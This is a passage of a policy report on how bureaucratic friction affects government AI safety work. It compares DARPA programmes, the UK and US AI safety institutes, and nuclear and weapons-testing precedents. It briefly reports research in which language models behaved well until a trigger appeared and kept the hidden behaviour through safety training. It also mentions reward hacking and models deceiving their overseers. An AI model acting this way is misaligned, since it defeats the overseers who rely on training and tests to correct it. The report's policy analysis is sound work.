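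GARD produced Armory, to which researchers could add new attacks as they invented them. TrojAI's collections of clean and tampered models became a standard resource in the field. Its detectors were harder to reuse, because a method that worked on images often failed on text and took considerable work to adapt. The teams still moved from images to text, computer networks and eventually language models as IARPA changed the rounds.

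A government project may therefore do better at building test platforms than at developing defences for a particular model. This fits the expectation that friction harms some kinds of safety work more than others. But it is only a tendency in three programmes, and tools are easier to keep useful than defences, whoever builds them, because nobody is trying to defeat the tools.

### AIQ and SABER

DARPA's newer programmes show what it thinks earlier work left undone. In the 2024 call that launched AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified), DARPA wrote that methods for guaranteeing what an AI system can and can't do "do not currently exist". Researchers in the programme are testing whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can provide such guarantees and predict when an ability will appear. DARPA expects the work to cover generative AI, whose rise made much of GARD and TrojAI look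 dated.

AIQ has no published final results yet. The software company Kitware won a $3.7 million contract to develop an evaluation framework and test AI systems for the programme, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Kitware announced the contract in December 2025, 18 months after the call, though the work may have started earlier.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) addresses a different weakness of earlier research. DARPA says that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could look inside the model. Nobody knows how well these attacks would work in a real military operation. The programme aims to set up an expert team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions. HigherGov's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield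 Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) records that DARPA issued the call on 12 March 2025, with proposals due on 3 June.

Language models are outside SABER's scope. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), published more than two years after ChatGPT came out, says the programme focuses on discriminative AI, meaning systems that sort inputs into categories, such as software that identifies vehicles in images. The military uses such classifiers and has good reason to test them, so it would be unfair to attribute this focus to slowness. But it shows that a state's safety research can follow the needs of the agency funding it, even when the most dangerous AI systems are of another kind.

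XAI's managers wrote in 2021 that the fear of an AI catastrophe had become a distant curiosity. They were trying to help soldiers and analysts use AI sensibly, so it would be a mistake to judge their work by how well it prepared anyone for a model that deceives its overseers.

### Capability programmes from the same years

The capability programmes DARPA ran at the same time, under broadly similar procedures, are the nearest thing to a control group. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) describes two that used machine learning for radio. In the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, teams built radios that used AI to share frequencies without planning in advance. DARPA scheduled two preliminary competitions and a championship over three years. RF Machine Learning Systems developed ways to recognise individual transmitters and detect unusual signals. It had funding from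 at least 2018 to 2020, and DARPA planned to finish developing its algorithms in 2020.

| Programme | Type of work | Planned length |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Safety | 4 years |
| GARD | Safety | 4 years, for the Intel team |
| Spectrum Collaboration Challenge | Capability | 3 years |
| RF Machine Learning Systems | Capability | At least 3 budget years |

The safety programmes' slightly longer schedules don't show that friction slowed them more, because DARPA chose the lengths in advance. The radio teams also had an easier target to measure, whereas XAI's evaluator spent part of the first phase working out how to measure a good explanation. If every programme had the same nine-month wait, the slowdown factor would be 1.25 for three years of work and 1.19 for four, so friction would slow the shorter capability programmes slightly more.

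Funding doesn't explain much either. DARPA budgeted about $45 million for the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge over three fiscal years, most of it in the first two. XAI's estimated $9 million to $22 million a year is on a similar scale, so DARPA didn't obviously underfund its safety programme to pay for capability work.

Overall, the comparison fits roughly equal friction better than a large difference, but two capability programmes are a very small sample. None of these programmes had to buy anything comparable to the computing cluster in the earlier purchasing example, and purchases of that size are the feature of frontier AI development most likely to cause friction for capability work. DARPA requested $409 million for all its AI research in fiscal year 2020, according to Inside Defense, which is less than half the price of that one cluster.

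### How much friction can explain

The timeline compares government safety work with private capability work, so the government programmes may have fallen behind because governments are slow, because safety research is hard, or because companies spent far more on capability. Separating these causes would require a private programme with the same aims, budget and starting date as XAI or GARD, and none exists. Adebayo and colleagues' test shows that a small outside team can find an important flaw quickly, but testing other people's methods is a smaller task than inventing better ones.

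The difficulty of the problems probably explains more of the programmes' disappointing results than bureaucratic friction does. Companies and universities were free to work on the same problems without waiting for DARPA, and they mostly haven't solved them. Reese and colleagues write that defences against backdoors in language models lag behind attacks across the whole field. They also describe research in which language models behaved well until a trigger appeared, and standard safety training did not remove the bad behaviour.

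The wait between DARPA's call for proposals and the start of research did less to make the results out of date than choosing a problem and then working on it for four years. For XAI, the wait was nine of the roughly 57 months between the call and the planned end, or about a sixth. For GARD, it was at most 14 months, or a little under a quarter. Even if DARPA had signed every contract on the day of the call, XAI would have finished in 2020, about when GPT-3 came out, and its methods would still have been for older kinds of AI.

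A government AI project would probably have more friction than DARPA because it would be much larger, with more managers between the director and the research, and much of its work would be secret. SABER has already moved somewhat in this direction. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes the open session of its meeting for applicants, where a security review came before the manager's own presentation. DARPA's record is therefore closer to a best case for the state, at least where researchers don't already have access to the newest models within their own organisation.

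## How fast government AI safety institutes have worked

DARPA's teams had about four years to study a problem. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models around the time companies release them, so a delay of a few weeks can mean that a warning comes after the public already has the model. Both are public bodies that do safety work and don't build frontier models. They began with similar jobs, but their governments have since treated them very differently.

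### Two institutes with similar origins

The British institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and launched at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit in November 2023. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute the same month and placed it in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

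| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million or $15 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Six small teams, none of them hiring in late September 2026 |
| Power to make companies hand over models | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with the companies | By agreement with the companies |
| Who can work there | Some posts require two years' residence in the UK | US citizens |
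| Leadership | Interim director | Acting director, who also runs NIST |

The British budget and staff figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the American budget as $10 million, about an eighth of the British figure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. Even on the higher figure, the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, spends roughly a fifth as much as Britain.

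Each body calls itself a startup within government, so the label says little about how freely either can work.

Their research differs too. The British institute studies alignment, how to control a model that may be misaligned, hacking, and safeguards against misuse. It also has a public library of evaluation tools, Inspect, that other researchers can build on. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its teams cover agent security, real-world use, chemistry and biology, hacking, frontier assessment and partnerships. None is devoted to alignment or interpretability, though the agent security team looks at reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by cheating.

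This is roughly what one would expect from the argument about legibility, since the US centre has kept the work whose results officials can most easily use. But the British institute also answers to ministers and still employs alignment researchers, so a state can evidently choose to support less measurable work.

### Hiring at the UK institute

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, which the Civil Service Commission enforces. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute told the Commission that it had trouble recruiting under these rules. The specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

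The law lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. DSIT argued that the institute had to start quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot of "Class Approvals", which let the institute recruit a small number of people for certain types of role within agreed limits. The institute still had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. Once the Commission was satisfied with the reports, it allowed more appointments.

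A class approval works much like the standing contracts that speed up small purchases, because the regulator agrees to the terms once rather than for every case. The institute has used exceptions for some important posts, including a head of testing, approved for 24 months in April 2025, and a head of alignment, approved five days later (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

If a three-month evaluation needs a specialist and the hiring competition takes three months, the evaluation takes twice as long as it would with no hiring delay, a slowdown factor of 2. The factor falls to about 1.08 if she can start within a week.

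Fast hiring is also useful later, because the exceptions are temporary. If each appointment lasts 24 months and the post then stays empty for three, the work takes 12.5% longer than it would with no gaps. A one-week gap adds only about 1%. Managers know when each appointment ends, so they could avoid much of this delay by recruiting in advance, but a specialist may also leave before a two-year contract ends.

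The evidence for the exemption's success comes from the regulator that granted it and the institute that asked for it. Neither says how long the institute's hires now take, so the one-week standard is a goal that the institute may not have met. The Commission started with a few posts and expanded the scheme as it gained confidence. A government that took over a laboratory with thousands of staff would need many more exceptions at once, before anyone had a record of using them well.

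The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations, so a government project could ask for the same treatment for its capability engineers. If it succeeded, safety teams would lose their relative advantage.

### Pay, purchasing and vetting

The institute can also pay some staff far more than the usual civil-service rates. An advert reposted by the jobs site Jobijoba offers £145,000 for one senior post, combining a £68,770 base salary with a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". According to the advert, the job is outside the government's normal pay framework for digital specialists because it requires deep expertise in frontier AI. A separate DSIT advert lists an employer's pension contribution of £24,624 for a research scientist on £85,000.

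If all 100 technical staff earned £145,000, their pay would total £14.5 million, or about 22 percent of the institute's budget. The same payroll would exceed the US centre's entire budget on either estimate. Exempting the US centre from the pay rules would therefore help it little unless Congress also gave it more money.

There is no sign of a similar exemption for purchasing. According to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), the department was sounding out suppliers in early 2025 about a standing arrangement for the institute's research and development services. That arrangement would still follow the ordinary purchasing rules.

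The institute can get computing power more easily, because it has priority access to a public research computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The programme's builders still had to buy the machines, with whatever delays that involved, but the institute's safety researchers don't need to repeat that process for their own experiments.

Vetting still restricts hiring. The post advertised at £145,000 requires security clearance and a willingness to undergo a stricter check, Developed Vetting. But the minimum for security clearance is two years' residence in the UK, so many foreign researchers could qualify. The US centre accepts only citizens, even though its main work is leading unclassified evaluations. The citizenship rule that made clearance such a burden for a classified project therefore limits the US centre too.

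### The UK's alignment grants

The AI Security Institute also funds outside safety research. On 19 February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of its Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. By then, new partners had brought the fund's total to £27 million, which would average £450,000 per project if the first 60 received all of it.

That is more than the largest Fast Grant, which was $500,000. It could also fund a small team for a year or two, so waiting for the money matters less than it would for a brief test.

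Equal friction helped in the safety-margin model because of outside work, and the grants add to that work. Research on the theory of supervision, or on openly published models, could continue even if a secretive American project excluded outsiders.

The fund also weakens the claim that public agencies can't support exploratory alignment research. On its recruitment page, the AI Security Institute tells applicants that they will have the freedom to pursue "research bets without product pressure". This is weak evidence of what working there is like. The grants are stronger evidence that public agencies can support such research, because officials approved the money, though it's too early to know how much the 60 projects will achieve or how unusual their ideas are.

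### Changes at the US centre

The US centre has spent much of 2026 without a settled leader. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department decided on another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was completing the formalities for joining. AP describes Burns as having been hired and fired within days.

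Fall resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department as saying that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would lead the centre for the time being. Raman had been in office for only three weeks. A department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. In early November, almost 16 weeks later, the centre still had no permanent head.

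The centre's place in the government was also changing. It formally reports directly to Raman, but a plan would move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Jay Clayton and his new Super Intelligence Force now coordinate AI policy at a level above all of them.

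In November AP reported, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. Both outcomes are plausible. With fewer managers to convince, a tester might get an urgent warning to the president sooner, but it would also be easier for one official to suppress the warning.

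Staffing seems to have stalled. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, lists all six teams as "not hiring at this time". FedScoop reports that Kratsios told a House hearing the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He also said that government struggles to recruit AI testers, who can easily earn more in private companies. Faster hiring procedures can't help while there are no vacancies.

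Little of this is bureaucratic friction in the strict sense. Ordinary procedure doesn't require a department to replace its chosen director during his first weeks or leave the post empty afterwards. Those were political decisions, and nobody has presented them as a way to reduce risk. An institute with excellent purchasing and hiring rules can still lose months when senior officials change their minds.

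### Testing agreements and new duties

Despite the upheaval, the centre has kept its agreements with companies and added others. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that include testing before release. According to the announcement, the centre also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The plan gave the centre 17 tasks, from the science of measuring AI to the analysis of foreign competition. An annual budget of $10 million to $15 million would provide less than $1 million for each.

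The centre's name change in the autumn brought little new work. Its current duties are largely those the Commerce Department listed when the centre became CAISI, with "AI" changed to "SI". It still offers companies voluntary agreements, leads unclassified evaluations and helps industry write voluntary standards.

The bigger change came from the executive order of 2 June, which told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. These agencies decide when a model is capable enough to be covered, and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some of the government's most urgent evaluation work thus went to bodies that already handle secrets, while the US centre kept the unclassified work.

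Leading AI companies signed a White House accord in September. Checking whether they keep their promises could have become another duty of the centre, but the administration has not said who will do it. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn told AP that the government's evaluators have an "unclear mission" if companies are also encouraged to test themselves or hire private testers.

### A month for one evaluation

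The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US centre completed its assessment of the model on 8 July, and NIST published it on 17 July.

| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| Release to finished assessment | 22 days |
| Finished assessment to publication | 9 days |
| Whole period | 31 days |

Z.ai published the model's weights, and anyone could download them on the first day, so none of the 31 days was spent waiting for the company's permission. The first 22 days include the tests, the analysis and perhaps a wait for staff or chips. If the last nine were all friction, the slowdown factor for publishing the result would be about 1.4. But some of those nine days were probably spent on checking and editing that a careful laboratory would also do.

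A month seems respectable for the amount of work. The testers compared GLM-5.2, probably the most capable model with published weights at the time, with earlier models. They found its general abilities similar to those of a leading American model from December 2025 and its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026. They also tested whether it refused dangerous requests and how well it resisted hijacking attempts.

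A month after release was still too late to contain the danger. People can remove the safeguards from a model they run on their own computers, and Z.ai could not recall the copies they had already downloaded. An assessment could warn companies about the model or help them defend their networks, but only a test before release could have informed a decision to withhold the weights. The centre would have needed Z.ai's cooperation to run that test.

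This is a single case, and a model from a foreign rival may get unusual priority. The centre may also work faster on American models it receives before release, because it can prepare with the developer, but much of the relevant record isn't public.

### Results the public never sees

In June, newspapers reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration asking it to let the centre keep publishing (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that some work must be secret and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that public findings help other researchers. He also argued that the centre's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe products.

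The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared more than five weeks after the first report of the order, so the order can't have stopped all publication immediately. The order may have allowed reports on Chinese models, which support the administration's case for American ones. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November AP wrote that the centre no longer published its research.

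A secret evaluation can still be useful. The developer may fix a flaw that testers report privately, and officials may prepare for an attack without telling attackers what to try. But outsiders can't tell whether the testers needed two weeks or six months, so they lack the evidence to judge whether friction is getting worse.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Carmakers may dislike the results, but buyers can use them to choose a car. The AI centre, by contrast, depends on companies to lend it unreleased models, and the public may now never learn what it found in them.

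### Friction, access and money

An institute can deliver a late result for several reasons, and they need different remedies. Suppose a test takes w days without friction, the institute's slowdown factor is f_s, and the company provides the model a days before release. The result then arrives

f_s·w − a

days after release. A negative number means it arrives before release. The table uses w = 22, the time the US centre needed for GLM-5.2, although some of that time may itself have been friction.

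| Slowdown factor | Access 7 days before release | Access 30 days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 days late | 8 days early |
| 1.5 | 26 days late | 3 days late |
| 2 | 37 days late | 14 days late |

With a week's access, even an institute with no friction finishes its test too late. With 30 days, the length of the voluntary process in the June order, it finishes in time if its slowdown factor stays below about 1.36. Earlier access therefore helps more than simpler paperwork when the institute has only a week, but when it has 30 days, a moderate amount of paperwork can delay the test until it can no longer influence the release.

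Giving an institute earlier access to a model only partly solves the access problem, because companies often keep changing the model until its release. Tests of an early version may miss a danger that later training introduces. The institute could repeat the tests for the most serious dangers on the final version, but it would need staff and computing power ready at short notice.

Lack of money also delays work. An outside evaluation costing $600,000, like the one in the purchasing example, would take 6 percent of a $10 million budget. Sixteen of them would use nearly all of it, leaving little for staff. A poorly funded institute must therefore test fewer models or test them less thoroughly, even if its paperwork is quick. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, so at least one of the companies the centre tests seems to want it to be stronger.

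Testing AI systems is also getting harder. Many new systems are agents, which take many actions on their own. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, told AP that earlier methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake, perhaps by sending the traveller's passport details to a stranger, so testers have to examine every step. An evaluation of agents might therefore take twice as long as an older test without any additional friction, and anyone comparing the two times would be wrong to blame the institute for the difference.

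On these criteria, the main constraints on the US centre in 2026 appear to be money, political decisions and secrecy. The British government has removed at least some friction in hiring and pay at its institute and given it a much larger budget, so the institute's most obvious remaining constraint is its dependence on companies. The two countries differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed.

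### Testing from outside and working inside

A government project would own the models it tests, so its leaders could make *a* in the formula above as long as they wished. This might more than make up for a slower institute if the researchers had clearance to see the model.

But unlike a safety team inside the project, the British institute doesn't share its budget, staff or priority access to computing power with a capability team. When its leaders asked for an exception to the hiring rules, they didn't have to compete with a director who wanted the same exception for 200 training engineers. An internal safety team probably would have to, and it would need support from managers whose careers might depend on finishing the next model.

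Neither institute develops frontier models, so their records also can't be used to estimate the slowdown factor for capability work (f_c) or the ratio f_c/f_s. They do show that a government can reduce the slowdown factor for safety work (f_s) when it wants to, and that another government may let comparable work run short of staff and leaders.

One way to keep the institute's advantages would be to leave it outside the project, with its own funding and a legal right to test every model the project builds. Neither institute has that right over private companies today. The government could more easily grant the right over its own laboratory because no private owner could object, though the project's director and more senior officials might.

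## Which delays governments remove when they are in a hurry

Most of the rules that would slow a government AI project allow exceptions. Officials can skip competition for a contract, give someone temporary access to secrets or, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute, relax the hiring rules. How much safety and capability work are each slowed therefore depends partly on who gets the exceptions. A senior official has time to fight for only a few, and will probably choose the ones that help with what the president asks about most. In a project founded to beat China, that is more likely to be the next model than an interpretability study.

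### How waivers change the arithmetic

In the earlier example, friction was 1.5 for both kinds of work, and the project's researchers made 40 units of safety progress in the six years before the dangerous level arrived. Now suppose officials waive every rule that slows capability work and none that slows safety work. Then f_c falls to 1 while f_s stays at 1.5, so the dangerous level arrives after four years and the researchers make only 26.7 units of progress. People outside the project also lose two years, and total safety progress falls from 52 units to 34.7.

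Officials might not grant the waivers until a rival gets close. If they wait three years, capability is already at 50 and safety work at 20. Capability then reaches 100 in two more years, and the researchers finish with 33.3 units of safety work. A late waiver takes less time from safety researchers overall than an early one, but some of the lost time comes from the stage when they finally have capable models to study. Capability rises from 80 to 100 in 0.8 years with the waiver, compared with 1.2 years under equal friction.

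Fast-tracking capability work can also slow safety work further, because both need the same officials. For example, an approvals office might handle 20 requests a month and have a backlog of 40, with 12 new requests a month from capability teams and 8 from safety teams. If it takes requests in order, everyone waits two months. If it always takes capability requests first, those soon go through almost at once, but each safety request waits five months, because the backlog is now all safety requests and the office has time for only eight of them a month. Even if the rules for evaluations stay the same, a three-month evaluation then takes eight months instead of five, a slowdown factor of 2.7 instead of 1.7.

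### The Loss-of-Fluid Test

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed it. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter of the laboratory's official history, describes how the AEC's safety research fell behind the reactors it was licensing.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a coolant pipe breaks, a backup system has to get water to the fuel before it melts. By the mid-1960s companies were designing reactors far larger than any the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had demonstrated, and nobody had shown that the backup systems would work at that size.

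In 1963 Phillips, the company that ran the AEC's test site in Idaho, began a $19.4 million programme called the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT. It planned to build a small 50-megawatt reactor and deliberately withhold its coolant.

| Date | Safety research | Reactor building |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Phillips begins LOFT and later expects to run the test in the winter of 1968 | A New Jersey utility announces a 515-megawatt plant |
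| 1965 | Phillips redesigns LOFT for a new type of fuel casing | General Electric and Westinghouse are designing 1,000-megawatt reactors |
| May 1968 to October 1970 | Construction of LOFT stops completely | Utilities keep applying for licences |
| August 1972 | LOFT's completion date keeps slipping | The AEC and two utilities launch a large demonstration of the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses |
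| 1978 | LOFT begins its nuclear tests | |

Some of the delay was technical rather than bureaucratic. Phillips had to redesign the experiment because commercial reactors had switched to another metal for the fuel casing. Some AEC staff also doubted that they could learn much about large reactors from a small one.

But much of the delay came from Milton Shaw, who had run the AEC's reactor development division since late 1964. When LOFT was about a tenth finished, he stopped the work so that the contractor could redo it under strict quality rules. His argument was serious, since an experiment with unreliable parts may give results that nobody can repeat. Yet the new standards were so high that suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps. Meanwhile, AEC officials argued about the purpose of the test and held back money that Congress had already provided.

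According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility*, LOFT ran 38 accident scenarios between 1978 and 1985. The first test came about fifteen years after the programme began, though staff had expected it after about five. The complete halt in construction accounts for only about a quarter of that ten-year delay. When operators cut off the coolant in one of the tests, *Time* reported critics' complaint that nobody had really tested a core cooling system in 27 years of atomic power.

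No rule required utilities to wait for LOFT's results before getting a licence, so they didn't need a waiver. The AEC's regulators wanted the results but had no research budget of their own and couldn't order the tests. They were reluctant to allow plants near cities. Shaw, the commissioners and the responsible committee in Congress resisted costs that might harm a young industry.

Between November 1970 and March 1971, a cheaper experiment in Idaho showed that the missing knowledge mattered. Scientists tested Semiscale, a simulated reactor with electric heating, and found that after certain accidents, steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core at all. The AEC held hearings and tightened its licensing requirements, putting the new ones into effect immediately, without the usual time for comment. A government can therefore waive a procedure for the sake of safety too, at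 least after its own scientists have produced an alarming result.

Some of the Idaho staff suspected Shaw of taking LOFT's money for the breeder. In Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, a former Los Alamos employee similarly argues that Shaw steered the whole civilian programme towards the breeder. But Shaw's investigations also delayed the start-up of the Advanced Test Reactor, which the AEC used to test materials, so he doesn't seem to have invented the quality rules to obstruct safety research. The rules did the most harm to safety research because companies could go on selling reactors while LOFT waited. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Dixy Lee Ray, a later head of the AEC, moved safety research from Shaw's control to a division of its own, and Shaw left the agency.

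### Older nuclear weapons

Sandia, the national laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, warned in the 1970s that older weapons were not safe enough in accidents. By then its engineers had developed a design that protected much better against accidental detonation. But in early 1990, bombers on alert still carried the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that worried the weapons laboratories.

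In May 1990, Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that several types of warhead had had problems that could make them burst open and scatter radioactive material, but that all the weapons were now safe. The directors of the three laboratories undercut that assurance at the same hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). A House committee asked three physicists to investigate, and they reported that December. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), an extract from their report, describes the government's immediate steps, which included temporarily taking the SRAM-A missile off bombers on alert.

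At least ten years passed between Sandia's warnings and the removal of the missiles, but only about seven months passed between the Senate hearing and the panel's report. Officials moved much faster once Congress and the newspapers were asking about safety.

The gap doesn't prove that anyone gave new weapons priority over safe ones. Changing a warhead is slow and expensive, and by one 1991 estimate, bringing the remaining arsenal up to modern standards would have taken 10 to 20 nuclear test explosions. If the military expected to retire a weapon soon, it had a reason to wait. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for a smaller arsenal, later concluded in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the panel's concerns had mostly gone away, partly because the government had retired weapons. Secrecy probably mattered at least as much as priorities, since few people outside the weapons programme knew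 there was a safety problem.

### The Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs a small office that oversees tests of whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

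On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he justified the cut by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. Within seven days, civilians who lost their posts would get notice and contractor support would end. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

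The table shows the number of authorised civilian posts, from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All areas, including those not listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 94 people before the cut, including military staff. An August 2026 letter from two members of Congress (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) cites a GAO figure of 126 authorised civilian posts. Estimates of the cut therefore range from just over half to about three-quarters of the staff. The office has since regained some posts, and its cyber team is almost back to its old size.

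The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, or ones in areas where they lacked expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months after a support contract stopped. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes. It also described a higher risk that soldiers will receive weapons with undocumented faults, but didn't link any particular failure to the cut.

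Hegseth kept what the law required and removed much of the rest. The military can develop some new weapons through a faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, which the law doesn't explicitly place under the office's oversight. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 of these programmes, according to the lawmakers' letter. Some of the office's staff worry that the armed services could choose the faster route partly to avoid certain tests, in which case the fastest programmes would also be among the least tested.

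Congress responded in the defence act for 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Congress also asked for a report, due within 60 days of a spending law, on how the cut had affected testing. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) says the office still hadn't submitted the report in May.

By the end of July 2026, the office had also taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. The official may well be right, but removing them makes it harder for voters and outside engineers to notice when testing gets worse.

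### The January 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. The memo lists "blockers" that officials must eliminate, including obstacles in data sharing, authorizations to operate, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring (Department of War, 2026). A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in law.

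Hegseth's stated reason is that military AI is a race in which speed wins. He adds, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment and may have meant agreement between offices, not the aims of AI systems. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers such as testing and authorizations "operational risks".

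Some of these waivers could help safety work, since evaluators also need data, authorizations and colleagues. The memo directs the whole department to use its special hiring and pay powers for AI staff. But the leading projects must report every month on how fast they deploy AI and how quickly they update it, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. Officials can show the board those numbers when they want to hurry a deployment, but they have no comparable numbers for a study of whether a model deceives its users.

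Testing also differs from the other items on the list because it is itself safety work. If the board waives the paperwork around a test, f_s falls, but if it waives the test itself, the safety work doesn't happen, and counting that as a removed delay would be misleading. Under the strategy, soldiers should have new models within 30 days of public release. The US AI centre took 31 days to test GLM-5.2 and publish its assessment, so a similar evaluation that started on the release date would finish a day late.

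The Pentagon could try to make testing faster instead. In December 2025, GAO recommended involving testers when a programme first plans its purchases, and testing repeatedly during development. Engineers can then find faults while they are still cheap to fix, which speeds up the weapon's development as well as its testing. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five others. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

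The strategy also requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models within six months, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then allowed exemptions from its ban for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative. Anthropic sued. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that in October a bipartisan group of former officials asked an appeals court to reconsider its ruling in the dispute. Other companies accepted similar terms. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become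 an 'AI-first fighting force'* lists eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, whose services the department may use on classified systems.

The Department of Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer a similar power. The officer can now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, if the exception is legal and the reasons are recorded, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Congress, by contrast, has added some requirements. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 defence act. Many speed up adoption, but others require standards for the military's AI and a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating it.

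The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a list of what the board has waived. The strategy is mostly about using AI, so it shows what these officials treat as an obstacle but not how they would run a laboratory that trains frontier models.

### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover built up the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, now called Naval Reactors. It began in the late 1940s, and the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea in January 1955. Rickover was under pressure to deliver because the Navy badly wanted these ships, but he is famous for his strictness.

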